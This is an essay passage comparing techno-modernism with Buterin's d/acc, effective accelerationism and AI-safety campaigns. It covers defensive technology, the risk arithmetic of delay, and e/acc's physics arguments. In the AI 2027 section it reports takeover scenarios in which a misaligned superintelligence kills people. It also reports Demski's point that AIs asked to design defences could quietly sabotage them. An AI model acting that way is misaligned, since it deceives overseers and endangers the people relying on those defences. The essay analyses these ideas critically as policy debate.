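Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of differential technological development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

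He first asks whether a technology makes it easier to attack other people or to protect oneself, then sorts protective technologies by what they protect. For the large-scale physical world, he recommends sturdy infrastructure more than anti-missile systems, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. Protection against disease includes air filters, cheap air tests, ultraviolet lamps that inactivate airborne germs, and vaccines people can make locally within a month of an outbreak. Balvi, a fund he is involved with, pays for such projects on condition that they are open source.

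Buterin divides digital protection by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree about a thief who breaks into an online wallet, so tools against the thief count as cyber-defence. These include secure chips in phones and zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to let someone prove, for example, that she is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen she is. Reasonable people would often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods, so for that problem he wants "info-defence", such as Community Notes on the social network X, which displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve of.

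Buterin wants defence to be decentralised because he distrusts the people who would run a central one. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), argues that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He gives the example of Covid-19, when the World Health Organization took far too long to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and government-funded research may have started the pandemic (this is disputed). He also thinks that easy defence and political freedom reinforce each other. Switzerland was able to leave power with its cantons partly because mountains protected it, whereas people on the open Eurasian steppe had no such protection.

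He explains the combination by removing one part at a time. If people decentralise and accelerate without caring about defence, attack becomes easy, and sooner or later there is a catastrophe or a strongman takes over. If they accept central control for the sake of defence, they have to trust whoever holds that control. If they give up acceleration, they lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

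In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, a commentary on the original essay, Nielsen (2023) finds the essay much less high modernist than its rivals. But he thinks it shares a fault with them, because it still treats technology as something that experts do to everybody else, however beneficial. More practically, he complains that Buterin says profit won't lead companies to the right technologies but doesn't specify how markets should change. Safety is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little of it.

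Buterin has since offered a partial answer, a funding method he calls deep funding. Jurors each compare a few pairs of projects, judging which contributed more to some result. Competing AI models fill in the thousands of comparisons the jurors didn't make, and the models whose results best match the jurors' judgments determine who gets the money. It's an ingenious way to reward open-source programmers, but it's unclear whether it could pay for ventilation in every school.

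### Lions and lambs

Von Neumann also stated the main objection to any such programme, which is that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". If he was right, a fund for defensive technology will often pay for weapons as well.

Buterin concedes that some technologies help both attack and defence, and that their role can change over time. He compares the idea of defence to that of freedom, which people still find useful even though they argue over whether high taxes reduce it or the welfare state increases it. Nuclear weapons favour attack and nuclear power does not, and he sees the hard cases in between as a reason to understand the principle better.

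This seems right about air filters, which are very hard to use as weapons, but it is less convincing for the technologies that matter most here. Nielsen gives the example of brain-computer interfaces, which Buterin wants so that people can keep up with AI. They might help against a rogue superintelligence, but they might also create new ways to abuse people. Nielsen adds that an entirely obedient superintelligence would still be dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult, because the basic problem is how much power it gives anyone who controls it.

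It may be better to judge a technology by what happens once both attackers and defenders have it than by its purpose. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepts that an AI system that finds flaws in software helps attackers at first if only they have it. Once everyone has it, developers can run it before they release a program, and he expects defenders to win in the end. That is plausible for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but much less so for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in ten years. The same tool may therefore help defenders in one place and attackers in another for a long time.

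### Speeding up the defence or delaying the danger

The value of getting the order right is easy to calculate if someone supplies the dates. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in year 5 and an effective defence in year 9, and that in between there is a 3% chance of catastrophe each year. (All these figures are invented.) The chance of getting through four such years is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, so the total risk is 11.5%. In general, with a yearly risk *r* and a gap of *g* years, the risk is

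1 − (1 − *r*)^*g*.

If researchers bring the defence forward by two years, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk falls to 5.9%. If regulators instead delay the danger by two years, the effect is the same. The choice therefore depends on each option's drawbacks and whether it is feasible. A foreign competitor may ignore the delay, and the vaccine may take nine years however much money it gets. Delay also postpones any benefits of the dangerous technology, while early work on defence mostly just costs money.

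Slowing everything down equally does not reduce the risk in this example, because the danger arrives in year 7 and the defence in year 11, which still leaves a gap of four years. Partial protection can reduce the risk as much as an early cure. If better policing halves the yearly risk to 1.5%, the total risk over four years is again 5.9%.

Delay helps little if no defence ever arrives, as with Nielsen's dominant recipes. At 3% a year, the risk over fifty years of exposure is about 78%, and a two-year delay within that period only reduces it to 77%. People would then need to prevent the technology altogether or find a way to lower the yearly risk permanently.

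### What Buterin has said about AI since 2023

AI safety researchers raised a version of this problem with Buterin after his first essay. They argued that if superintelligence is only about six years away, there won't be time to build the defences, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology. He called this the most compelling argument against the essay, and in *d/acc* he accepted two temporary measures.

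Buterin proposes two measures. The first is legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop an AI system that causes harm. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment the AI hacks in the process, which would give almost everyone a reason to secure their computers. The second, for use only if liability proves too weak, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that shuts it down unless three international bodies sign an authorisation every week. Buterin thinks a laptop can do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, so both measures would eventually fail, and the defences would have to be ready by then.

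In 2025, Buterin responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He objects that the AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. The individual numbers are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that nearly everyone adopts all three measures and that their effects don't overlap.

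He doesn't claim that people would win such a war, but a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI already in a comfortable position. He sums up the policy as armouring the sheep instead of hunting down all the wolves. The policy is also his answer to Bostrom, since a powerful AI could take over a universal surveillance system and use it to attack.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that armour is sometimes impractical. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because making everyone wear body armour wouldn't work. He expects superintelligence to be similar, so the outcome would depend on whether the most powerful AIs are trustworthy. In the same discussion, Abram Demski pointed out that the AIs in the scenario would be designing the defences and could quietly do it badly. Tom Davidson was more hopeful, because a company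 could ask human experts to list promising defences and become suspicious if its AI had left out a good one. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defences tend to come first. He asked where the AI for talking people out of AI-induced psychosis was, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

Demski's objection seems the most serious, because the problem it raises would defeat even a defence that was affordable and ready in time. Buterin's best answer is the decentralised half of his programme, which requires several independent groups to have capable AI. But if those groups all use similar training methods, their AIs may all have the same faults.

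Buterin's general position has hardly changed. In February 2026 he wrote that his view of AI was about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). He has become more definite about speed. In November 2026, after dozens of local votes in the United States on whether to limit data centres, he said that slowing their expansion seemed "quite net good". According to Frances's *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026), he argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, and that the world needs the extra time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological risks. He added that slowing AI by a year would slow the rest of science by much less than a year.

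That last claim determines whether a delay helps. In the invented example, suppose that delaying AI by two years delays the defence by only one. The gap falls from four years to three, and the risk from 11.5% to 8.7%. If the defence depends on AI as much as the danger does, the gap stays the same and the delay doesn't reduce the risk. Buterin's 2025 response leaned towards this second case, since he expected advanced AI to speed up defensive work enormously. Which case applies may depend on the defence. Air filters already exist and mainly need money and installers, whereas software without exploitable flaws may well have to wait for better AI.

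### Can people steer technology?

None of this is much use if people can't control how technology develops. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that mankind had never gone back on a new invention, in a speech that Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* quotes at length. Nielsen, by contrast, thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones. He mentions asbestos, the pesticide DDT and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans.

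CFCs are the best example of governments controlling a dangerous technology. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every country eventually joined, and production collapsed. An international scientific panel now expects ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. But the danger was visible, only a few companies made the gases, substitutes were available, and no army needed CFCs to win a war.

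With solar power, governments encouraged a technology instead of banning one. From 2000 Germany guaranteed producers a generous price for solar electricity, Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand, and the price of panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s. Buterin cites this as proof that panels became cheap through deliberate effort rather than inevitably. He is probably right that subsidies made them cheap sooner, but it's hard to say how much sooner, since satellites and remote buildings needed panels anyway and mass production lowers the cost of most things. Panels also took decades to become cheap after Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical solar cell in 1954, which is too slow for people who expect superintelligence within ten years.

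Heritable human gene editing, which changes the DNA of embryos so that their descendants inherit the change, tests whether people can refrain from something they already know how to do. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none explicitly permitted it. One man broke the taboo, but he didn't start a rush. There hasn't been much temptation yet, because editing is still unsafe and most couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can screen embryos instead. Companies have recently begun raising money to make editing safer, which will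 be a harder test.

These cases are enough to refute Baldwin, but they don't show how often steering works, because people remember them for having gone fairly well. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI resembles that case more than it resembles spray cans, because armies want it and companies expect to make fortunes from it. Buterin himself thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster and expects them to demand exemptions from any rules. The AI company Mechanize goes further and denies that anyone can steer AI.

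### Failed predictions of doom

All these precautions make sense only if warnings of catastrophe deserve attention. Ben Landau-Taylor, who wrote the *Palladium* essay in 2026, argues that modern societies are drawn to such warnings whether or not they are sound. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The fear became popular right after the First World War, when writers and politicians of every kind began to predict that modern weapons would end civilisation.

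Civilisation survived the Second World War, which an earlier generation had feared would destroy it. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, much the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations expected radioactive fallout to make the Earth uninhabitable, then mass starvation in the 1970s, exhausted mines, poisoned rivers, nuclear winter and an unliveable climate, and the latest of these fears is about AI.

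He sees the same sequence each time. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions, which the careful ones state openly. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenario without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest. Nobody refutes the prediction, and those who made it rarely admit they were wrong.

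Much of this is persuasive as social history, but it has limits as evidence about AI. Landau-Taylor admits the most important one when he says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. An appetite for doom makes popular fear a poor guide to the danger, but it can't make the danger smaller. Suppose the probability that the public would fear an AI catastrophe is 90% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. Someone who gave the catastrophe a 5% chance before noticing the fear should then raise the estimate to about 7%. If the fear were equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 5%. Learning that people enjoy stories of doom is never a reason to go below 5%.

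A record of failed forecasts could give such a reason if the forecasts failed because their method was bad. Some of the forecasts on the list did fail that way. Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, but farmers grew far more food than he thought possible, and famines on the scale he described never came. The politicians who expected bombing to destroy civilisation were right that the bombing would happen, but civilisation survived it.

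Other predictions on the list failed because people heard the warning and acted on it. Landau-Taylor writes that wealthy countries mandated filters and waste treatment in the 1970s, and that industry replaced the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Nielsen describes this as a general difficulty, since a strong enough argument that a catastrophe is coming will probably lead people to prevent it. Anyone whose prediction failed can claim that their warning prevented the disaster, so this excuse should count only if someone acted against the specific danger before it was due, as governments did with CFCs. Ehrlich's prediction of famine is a mixed case. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug and the governments of India and Pakistan spread high-yield crops to prevent mass starvation, and they deserve some of the credit for averting it. But Ehrlich had written that hundreds of millions would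 starve in spite of any such programme, so he was still wrong about what people could do.

Nuclear winter belongs in neither group. The claim that a large nuclear war would fill the upper atmosphere with soot and ruin harvests around the world hasn't been tested directly, because there has been no such war. Landau-Taylor points out that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than the models predicted, which is relevant evidence, but some climate scientists still defend estimates of billions of deaths.

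*Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* compares hopes and fears about technology with older religious expectations of the end of the world, and finds that these habits of thought can lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks as well as overestimate them. An investor's certainty that AI will cure everything deserves as much suspicion as an activist's certainty that it will kill everyone.

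Landau-Taylor wants an argument with no critical step missing before he will believe in a new apocalypse. This is a reasonable request, and it has a precedent. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the atomic bomb, they could explain which material might sustain a chain reaction and why Germany's control of uranium mines mattered. Nielsen doubts that anyone can do the same for superintelligence, because if people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence.

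## How does it differ from effective accelerationism?

Effective accelerationists and techno-modernists both expect technology to keep improving life, but effective accelerationists mostly don't want anyone to direct it. They trust competition to find good uses for AI and eliminate bad ones, and they fear attempts to control AI more than AI itself. Some of them also think that growth in intelligence and energy use is worth having even if humans don't benefit.

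The movement's name, usually shortened to e/acc, is a dig at effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. He has admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay in The New Atlantis. That July, he and a pseudonymous co-founder, Bayeslord, set out the theory in a list of short notes.

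Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with the manifesto that so annoyed Yglesias. He named both founders among his "patron saints", and 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and called it a creed for the religion of progress. But the manifesto also contains arguments, and together with the founders' notes it makes a better case than its tone suggests.

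### Deaths from delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He thinks AI could help with many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

The best version of this argument is that the victims of delay go unnoticed. As in Buterin's complaint about delayed treatments, people who die waiting for a drug never learn that it could have saved them, and no official has to answer for their deaths. The founders debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen, whose episode notes include the complaint that "doomerism" has an "unpriced opportunity cost" and the question of whether people will botch AI as they botched nuclear power. Andreessen recalls that President Nixon wanted 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, and considers the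 failure to build them perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

Andreessen also argues that markets make innovation a kind of philanthropy. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors and their companies keep only about 2% of the value a technology creates, which leaves roughly fifty times as much for everyone else. Noah Smith starts from much the same fact but concludes that governments should pay for more research. Nordhaus was estimating how companies and their customers share the gains from higher productivity. He did not subtract harm to bystanders, so the ratio could be just as high for a product that poisoned people living nearby.

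Techno-modernists should accept that delay can kill people and that regulators tend to overlook this. But a company that releases a dangerous AI system too early can also cause preventable deaths, which by Andreessen's standard would also be a form of murder. Deciding whether to delay therefore requires estimating how many deaths each choice would cause, which Andreessen doesn't do.

### Who would do the slowing?

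The founders worry a great deal that a slowdown would need someone to enforce it. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Andreessen, Beff recalls that the group bonded over its dislike of effective altruism, AI safety, and people who "seek to control our lives".

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff argues that control from above fails for several reasons. Officials use simple models to predict what an intervention will do, but society is chaotic and keeps changing. They also see only part of it, because information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy. Total surveillance wouldn't solve this, since they would still have to reduce what they saw to ideas a human can understand. And if the people at the top become corrupt, the whole system goes wrong.

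The point about corruption is probably the best argument in e/acc. It applies directly to Bostrom's universal surveillance, and Buterin wants his defences decentralised for nearly the same reason. Suspicion is also reasonable when large AI companies ask for regulation. According to The New Atlantis, some observers think the companies hope for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit established firms.

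Power can also become concentrated without government help. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models, and if AI speeds up AI development, a small lead could become a large one. Andreessen counts monopolies and cartels among his enemies and says that markets prevent them. That is often true in the restaurant business, but it is much less certain in an industry where the leading product helps design its successor.

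He also relies on Hayek's argument that no central office can run an economy, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among millions of people. This is a strong objection to a ministry setting the price of bread, but a weaker one when the question is whether an unreleased AI system can help someone make a virus. The company that built the system may be the only party able to find out, and nobody else can learn the answer from market prices.

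### The argument from physics

Beff also offers a more ambitious argument, which starts with the origin of life. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat, a process he called dissipative adaptation. In Beff's account, life began this way, and evolution continues the process because organisms that copy themselves use more energy. Intelligence helps organisms find still more. Beff sees companies and states as larger organisms, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to whichever of them are most useful to civilisation.

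He concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it into more entropy (roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless). E/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow, become more intelligent and use more energy.

The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, which the physicist Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. Take a small system whose surroundings are at temperature *T*, and compare the probability that it follows a particular path with the probability that it runs the same path in reverse:

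P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*).

Here *Q* is the heat the system releases along the way and *k* is a constant of nature. If *Q* is 7*kT*, the forward path is about 1,100 times as likely as the reverse. Because *kT* is a tiny amount of energy, the ratio for a breaking cup is so large that nobody ever sees a broken cup reassemble.

The formula compares a path only with its own reversal, so it doesn't rank different futures by how much heat they release. A forest fire is enormously more likely than the same fire running backwards, but this gives no reason to expect the forest to burn tonight. England also compared different outcomes, whose likelihood depends on how much heat is released, how much energy each outcome contains and how easily the system can reach it. An arrangement that uses huge amounts of energy may be so hard to reach that it never occurs. At most, then, such arrangements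 are more likely when other things are equal, and Beff doesn't provide the evidence needed to extend this to a claim about stock markets.

Even if he is right about the direction of the universe, it doesn't follow that people should help it along. One contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls that inference the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what happens in nature is good. He says that when he raises this objection, effective accelerationists answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose.

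That answer replaces the question of what is good with what is possible. It also makes the movement unnecessary, because if the outcome were certain, it wouldn't need supporters and there would be no reason to worry about regulators. People resist natural processes all the time, often successfully. A reader of Beff's notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

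A more modest argument, which doesn't depend on the cosmic purpose, is that societies that find more energy and use it intelligently can do more for their members, and those that stop growing may lose out to rivals. Andreessen mostly argues this way. He wants abundant energy because it provides light, safety and warmth, and he proposes raising everyone's energy use to the American level and then multiplying that by a thousand. A techno-modernist might ask where the energy would come from and how it would affect the climate, but needn't object to the goal.

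Beff also cites R. A. Fisher's theorem from biology that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. Imagine two groups of companies of equal total size, one growing by 10% a year and the other shrinking by 10%. Average growth is zero at first. After a year the growing group makes up 55% of the total, so average growth rises to 1%. If the groups grow and shrink by 30% instead, it rises to 9%. A regulator who makes everyone do the same thing slows adaptation by reducing variety.

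This is a good argument for letting many people try many things. But fitness here means only the ability to multiply, and a virus or an addictive app may be very fit. The argument also assumes that the population survives its failures. Other companies carry on when a bad one goes bankrupt, but they can't if it has developed what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

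### E/acc and Nick Land

Beff notes that the British philosopher Nick Land also emphasised the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land and others developed accelerationism at Warwick University in the 1990s. Evans (2025) describes it as a strange, nihilistic theory that called for accelerating technology and capital beyond the human.

Land explains the theory through feedback in an essay that the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) republished. A thermostat uses negative feedback, correcting any drift to keep a room at the same temperature. Commerce and industry instead form a positive feedback loop, in which each stimulates the other and the whole process keeps accelerating. Land thinks this process has no purpose except its own growth, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He also thinks it is moving too fast for societies to deliberate about it, and that by the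 time people decide they have to act, it will be too late.

Correcting harms is negative feedback in this sense. Techno-modernists want civilisation to do this well, so Land's view is almost the opposite of theirs.

Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and lists him as a patron saint. Yet he insists that the machine "serves us" and that people will always be the masters of technology, while Land believes the reverse. Beff is closer to Land, since he writes of having faith in the process and of hastening its end point, a "technocapital singularity". Unlike Land, however, he gives the process a purpose, the growth of consciousness and intelligence in the universe.

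Land has expressed support for e/acc. Mother Jones' *Merchants of Death* (2024) traces e/acc to Land, whose views it describes as far-right, but says the movement's current supporters distance themselves from him. Unlike Land, some older accelerationists find e/acc embarrassing. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), whose writer came to the subject through the left-wing critic Mark Fisher, treats accelerationism as a name for revolutionary feeling and complains that e/acc has removed this entirely. The complaint seems fair. Left-wing accelerationists wanted technology to carry society beyond capitalism, and those around Land expected capitalism to dissolve society as people know it, whereas Andreessen wants cheaper goods, more jobs and a strong America.

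### Would it be good if AI replaced people?

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity could be a good outcome. Its supporters usually argue that a mind's value doesn't depend on what it is made of. They say parents don't see it as a catastrophe when their children outlive and surpass them. Some supporters reached this view without e/acc. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's "mind children" in 1988, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2023 that people should prepare for succession to AI instead of fearing it.

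Within e/acc, Beff comes closest to it. He writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, and counts himself among its post-humanists, who expect minds will have to move into non-biological materials to spread to the stars. He compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He also argues that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared what might branch off from it.

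This isn't the same as wanting people to die, because moving existing minds into machines would be very different from building new minds and letting the old ones perish. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong discussion, objects to "smears" by people who say Beff would welcome a murderous AI. According to this commenter, Beff has said that he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. If that is his reason, it is a strange one, since bad outcomes can still happen.

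Andreessen rejects successionism. He calls the techno-capital machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is", and he wants the human population to reach 50 billion and then keep growing on other planets. Bayeslord's published remarks address succession less directly. He has said he doesn't want to see another tweet claiming that e/acc opposes work on alignment, which he calls valuable "reliability engineering". Someone who welcomed humanity's replacement could also want reliable machines, so his view of succession remains unclear, but critics can't say the whole movement is indifferent to alignment.

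Much of Beff's case depends on whether consciousness helps a system compete. He thinks consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a disadvantage. If so, selection will favour conscious minds. But he only asserts these claims. If machines can outcompete people without feeling anything, the process he wants to accelerate could leave a universe full of activity but without conscious beings, which would be a disaster by his own standard.

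Even if he is right about consciousness, people alive today might reasonably prefer not to be replaced. The argument from our ancestors shows that humans gained when new species branched off, but not that the older species had any reason to be pleased. The founders' debate on Moment of Zen covered whether humans are now in the position of Neanderthals before modern humans arrived, which sounds more like a warning than a comfort.

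### Steering, welfare and markets

Despite their disagreements, techno-modernists and effective accelerationists both credit technology with most of the improvement in human life, want far more clean energy, including nuclear power, and reject the strict precautionary principle. Andreessen says he isn't a utopian. He believes in testing ideas empirically and making changes at the margin, which a techno-modernist could readily endorse. According to The New Atlantis, effective accelerationists want more people to make concrete plans for developing and stewarding new technology.

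Techno-modernism and effective accelerationism differ over who should direct technology. Beff would leave it to a free market to work out what to do with each new invention. This is sometimes technological determinism, but e/acc's own grievances imply that people can change technology's course. Andreessen blames a bad idea for stopping nuclear power, so he must think that people can hold a technology back for decades. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that everyone is responsible for it. In practice, then, effective accelerationists accept that choices matter but object to public bodies making them.

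Andreessen agrees that human welfare is the measure of success, while Beff only partly agrees. For Andreessen, welfare mostly means abundance, which he measures by falling prices. He concedes that people lose choices when machines decide for them, but thinks the freedom that comes with material abundance more than compensates. He openly accepts a bargain very close to the one Mumford called a bribe.

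The LessWrong commenter who defended Beff thinks the main difference is whether markets by themselves keep AI aligned with what people want. The argument for markets is that a company whose product disappoints its customers has to improve it or close, so AI companies will have to build systems that serve people. This works well when the person harmed is also the person paying, but it failed with leaded petrol, which went on sale in 1923. Drivers kept buying it because it made engines run better, while the exhaust damaged the brains of children who had no say. Doctors warned about the lead in the 1920s, but governments had to remove the fuel, and it was still sold for cars somewhere in the world until 2021.

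The Aral Sea is a good counterexample for Andreessen. It mostly dried up after Soviet planners diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton, and no customer, court or newspaper could stop them. Together, the two cases suggest that harm persists when the people suffering it have no power over those causing it, which can happen under either system.

Market discipline also depends on people holding the money. If AI agents run companies that mainly trade with other AI agents, those companies may no longer need to please human customers to survive. Beff's theory doesn't rule this out, because in his account resources flow to whatever is useful to civilisation, and civilisation needn't consist mostly of people.

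A techno-modernist wants regulation to detect and correct harms. Andreessen lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "existential risk" as names for a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation, so he treats many of the people who would do this work as part of the problem. Beff is a little less absolute, and likes "network states", new communities with different rules that would compete for members. People could learn a lot about housing or medical licensing from such competition, but it offers little protection against an engineered disease, which can spread from the most permissive community to all the others.

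### Is steering just central planning?

An effective accelerationist can reply that techno-modernism is a milder form of central planning. Deciding which technologies should come first requires knowing what each will do, when it will arrive and how the others will change it. The German foresters didn't know this about trees, which are much simpler than AI. Japan's trade ministry tried to direct AI in 1982, when it began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers for artificial intelligence. It chose specialised machines based on formal logic, but ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that the specialised ones became pointless.

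The reply works well against officials who try to pick the winning technology, but less well against limits on harm, which take less knowledge. A government that banned lead in petrol needed to know that lead was poisoning people, but it could leave companies to design the engines and replacement fuels.

Hayek accepted this distinction. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that rules against poisonous substances, or limits on working hours, were fully compatible with competition, provided their benefits exceeded their costs. He also recognised that factory smoke harms people and that the price of the goods does not reflect this harm. Andreessen lists Hayek as a patron saint but leaves out this part of his teaching.

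AI is still harder to regulate than lead, because regulators may have to act before they know what the harm will be, which requires something closer to a planner's forecast. This is a reason to prefer measures that need little foresight. For example, Buterin proposes both legal liability, which leaves each company to work out how to avoid doing damage, and cutting the world's computing power, which requires someone to judge when the danger is great enough. Techno-modernists who want to answer the charge of central planning should probably start with measures like liability, while admitting that it would come too late if a catastrophe left nobody to sue.

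### E/acc in American politics

In an early, informal Twitter poll, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right, according to The New Atlantis. The poll is weak evidence of the movement's politics. Its best-known supporters have since moved towards Donald Trump. Andreessen backed him in 2024, and after the election Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name.

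The new administration adopted several policies that e/acc had wanted. On 23 January 2025, Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. He had already revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. On 11 February, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, became a White House adviser on AI. In August the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

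Congress was less willing. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years.

It is hard to say how much e/acc influenced any of this, because companies can dislike regulation without accepting e/acc's theory of thermodynamics. The administration's stated goals also differ from Beff's. The January order aims at "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", and doesn't mention spreading intelligence through the universe. The government also intervened a good deal in the industry. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tighter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, research into making AI systems easier to understand and control, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The next month it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which anyone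 who accepts Hayek's knowledge problem has reason to worry about.

Accelerationism as a philosophy has fared worse. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (November 2025), Benjamin Noys, the critic who named it, wrote that it seemed to have disappeared or given way to more urgent debates. He was thinking mainly of the attempt to reach a postcapitalist future through technology, which has little to do with Andreessen's programme. Land, however, still has readers in Silicon Valley, where he is almost a mythic figure, according to Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. She describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House.

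Andreessen's firm, a16z, still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026, it reissued an October 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, in which the firm's two founders answer listeners' questions about the manifesto.

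## How does it differ from safety-focused positions?

Techno-modernism is less specific than safety-focused positions, which include a conclusion about AI in particular. A techno-modernist could think almost anything about how dangerous AI is. Someone who accepts all four techno-modernist claims might want to ban superintelligence or have no special rules for AI at all, depending on what they expect AI to do.

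### Stopping, setting conditions and slowing down

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can reliably choose what a very capable system will end up wanting, however careful its makers are. They want international monitoring of powerful chips everywhere, and suggest making it illegal to run more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without such monitoring. They don't object to superintelligence in principle, and Yudkowsky spent his early career hoping to build it.

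Other campaigners have named conditions for lifting a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, part of his weekly news round-up, that by November 2026 plaintiffs were also suing AI companies to make them stop.

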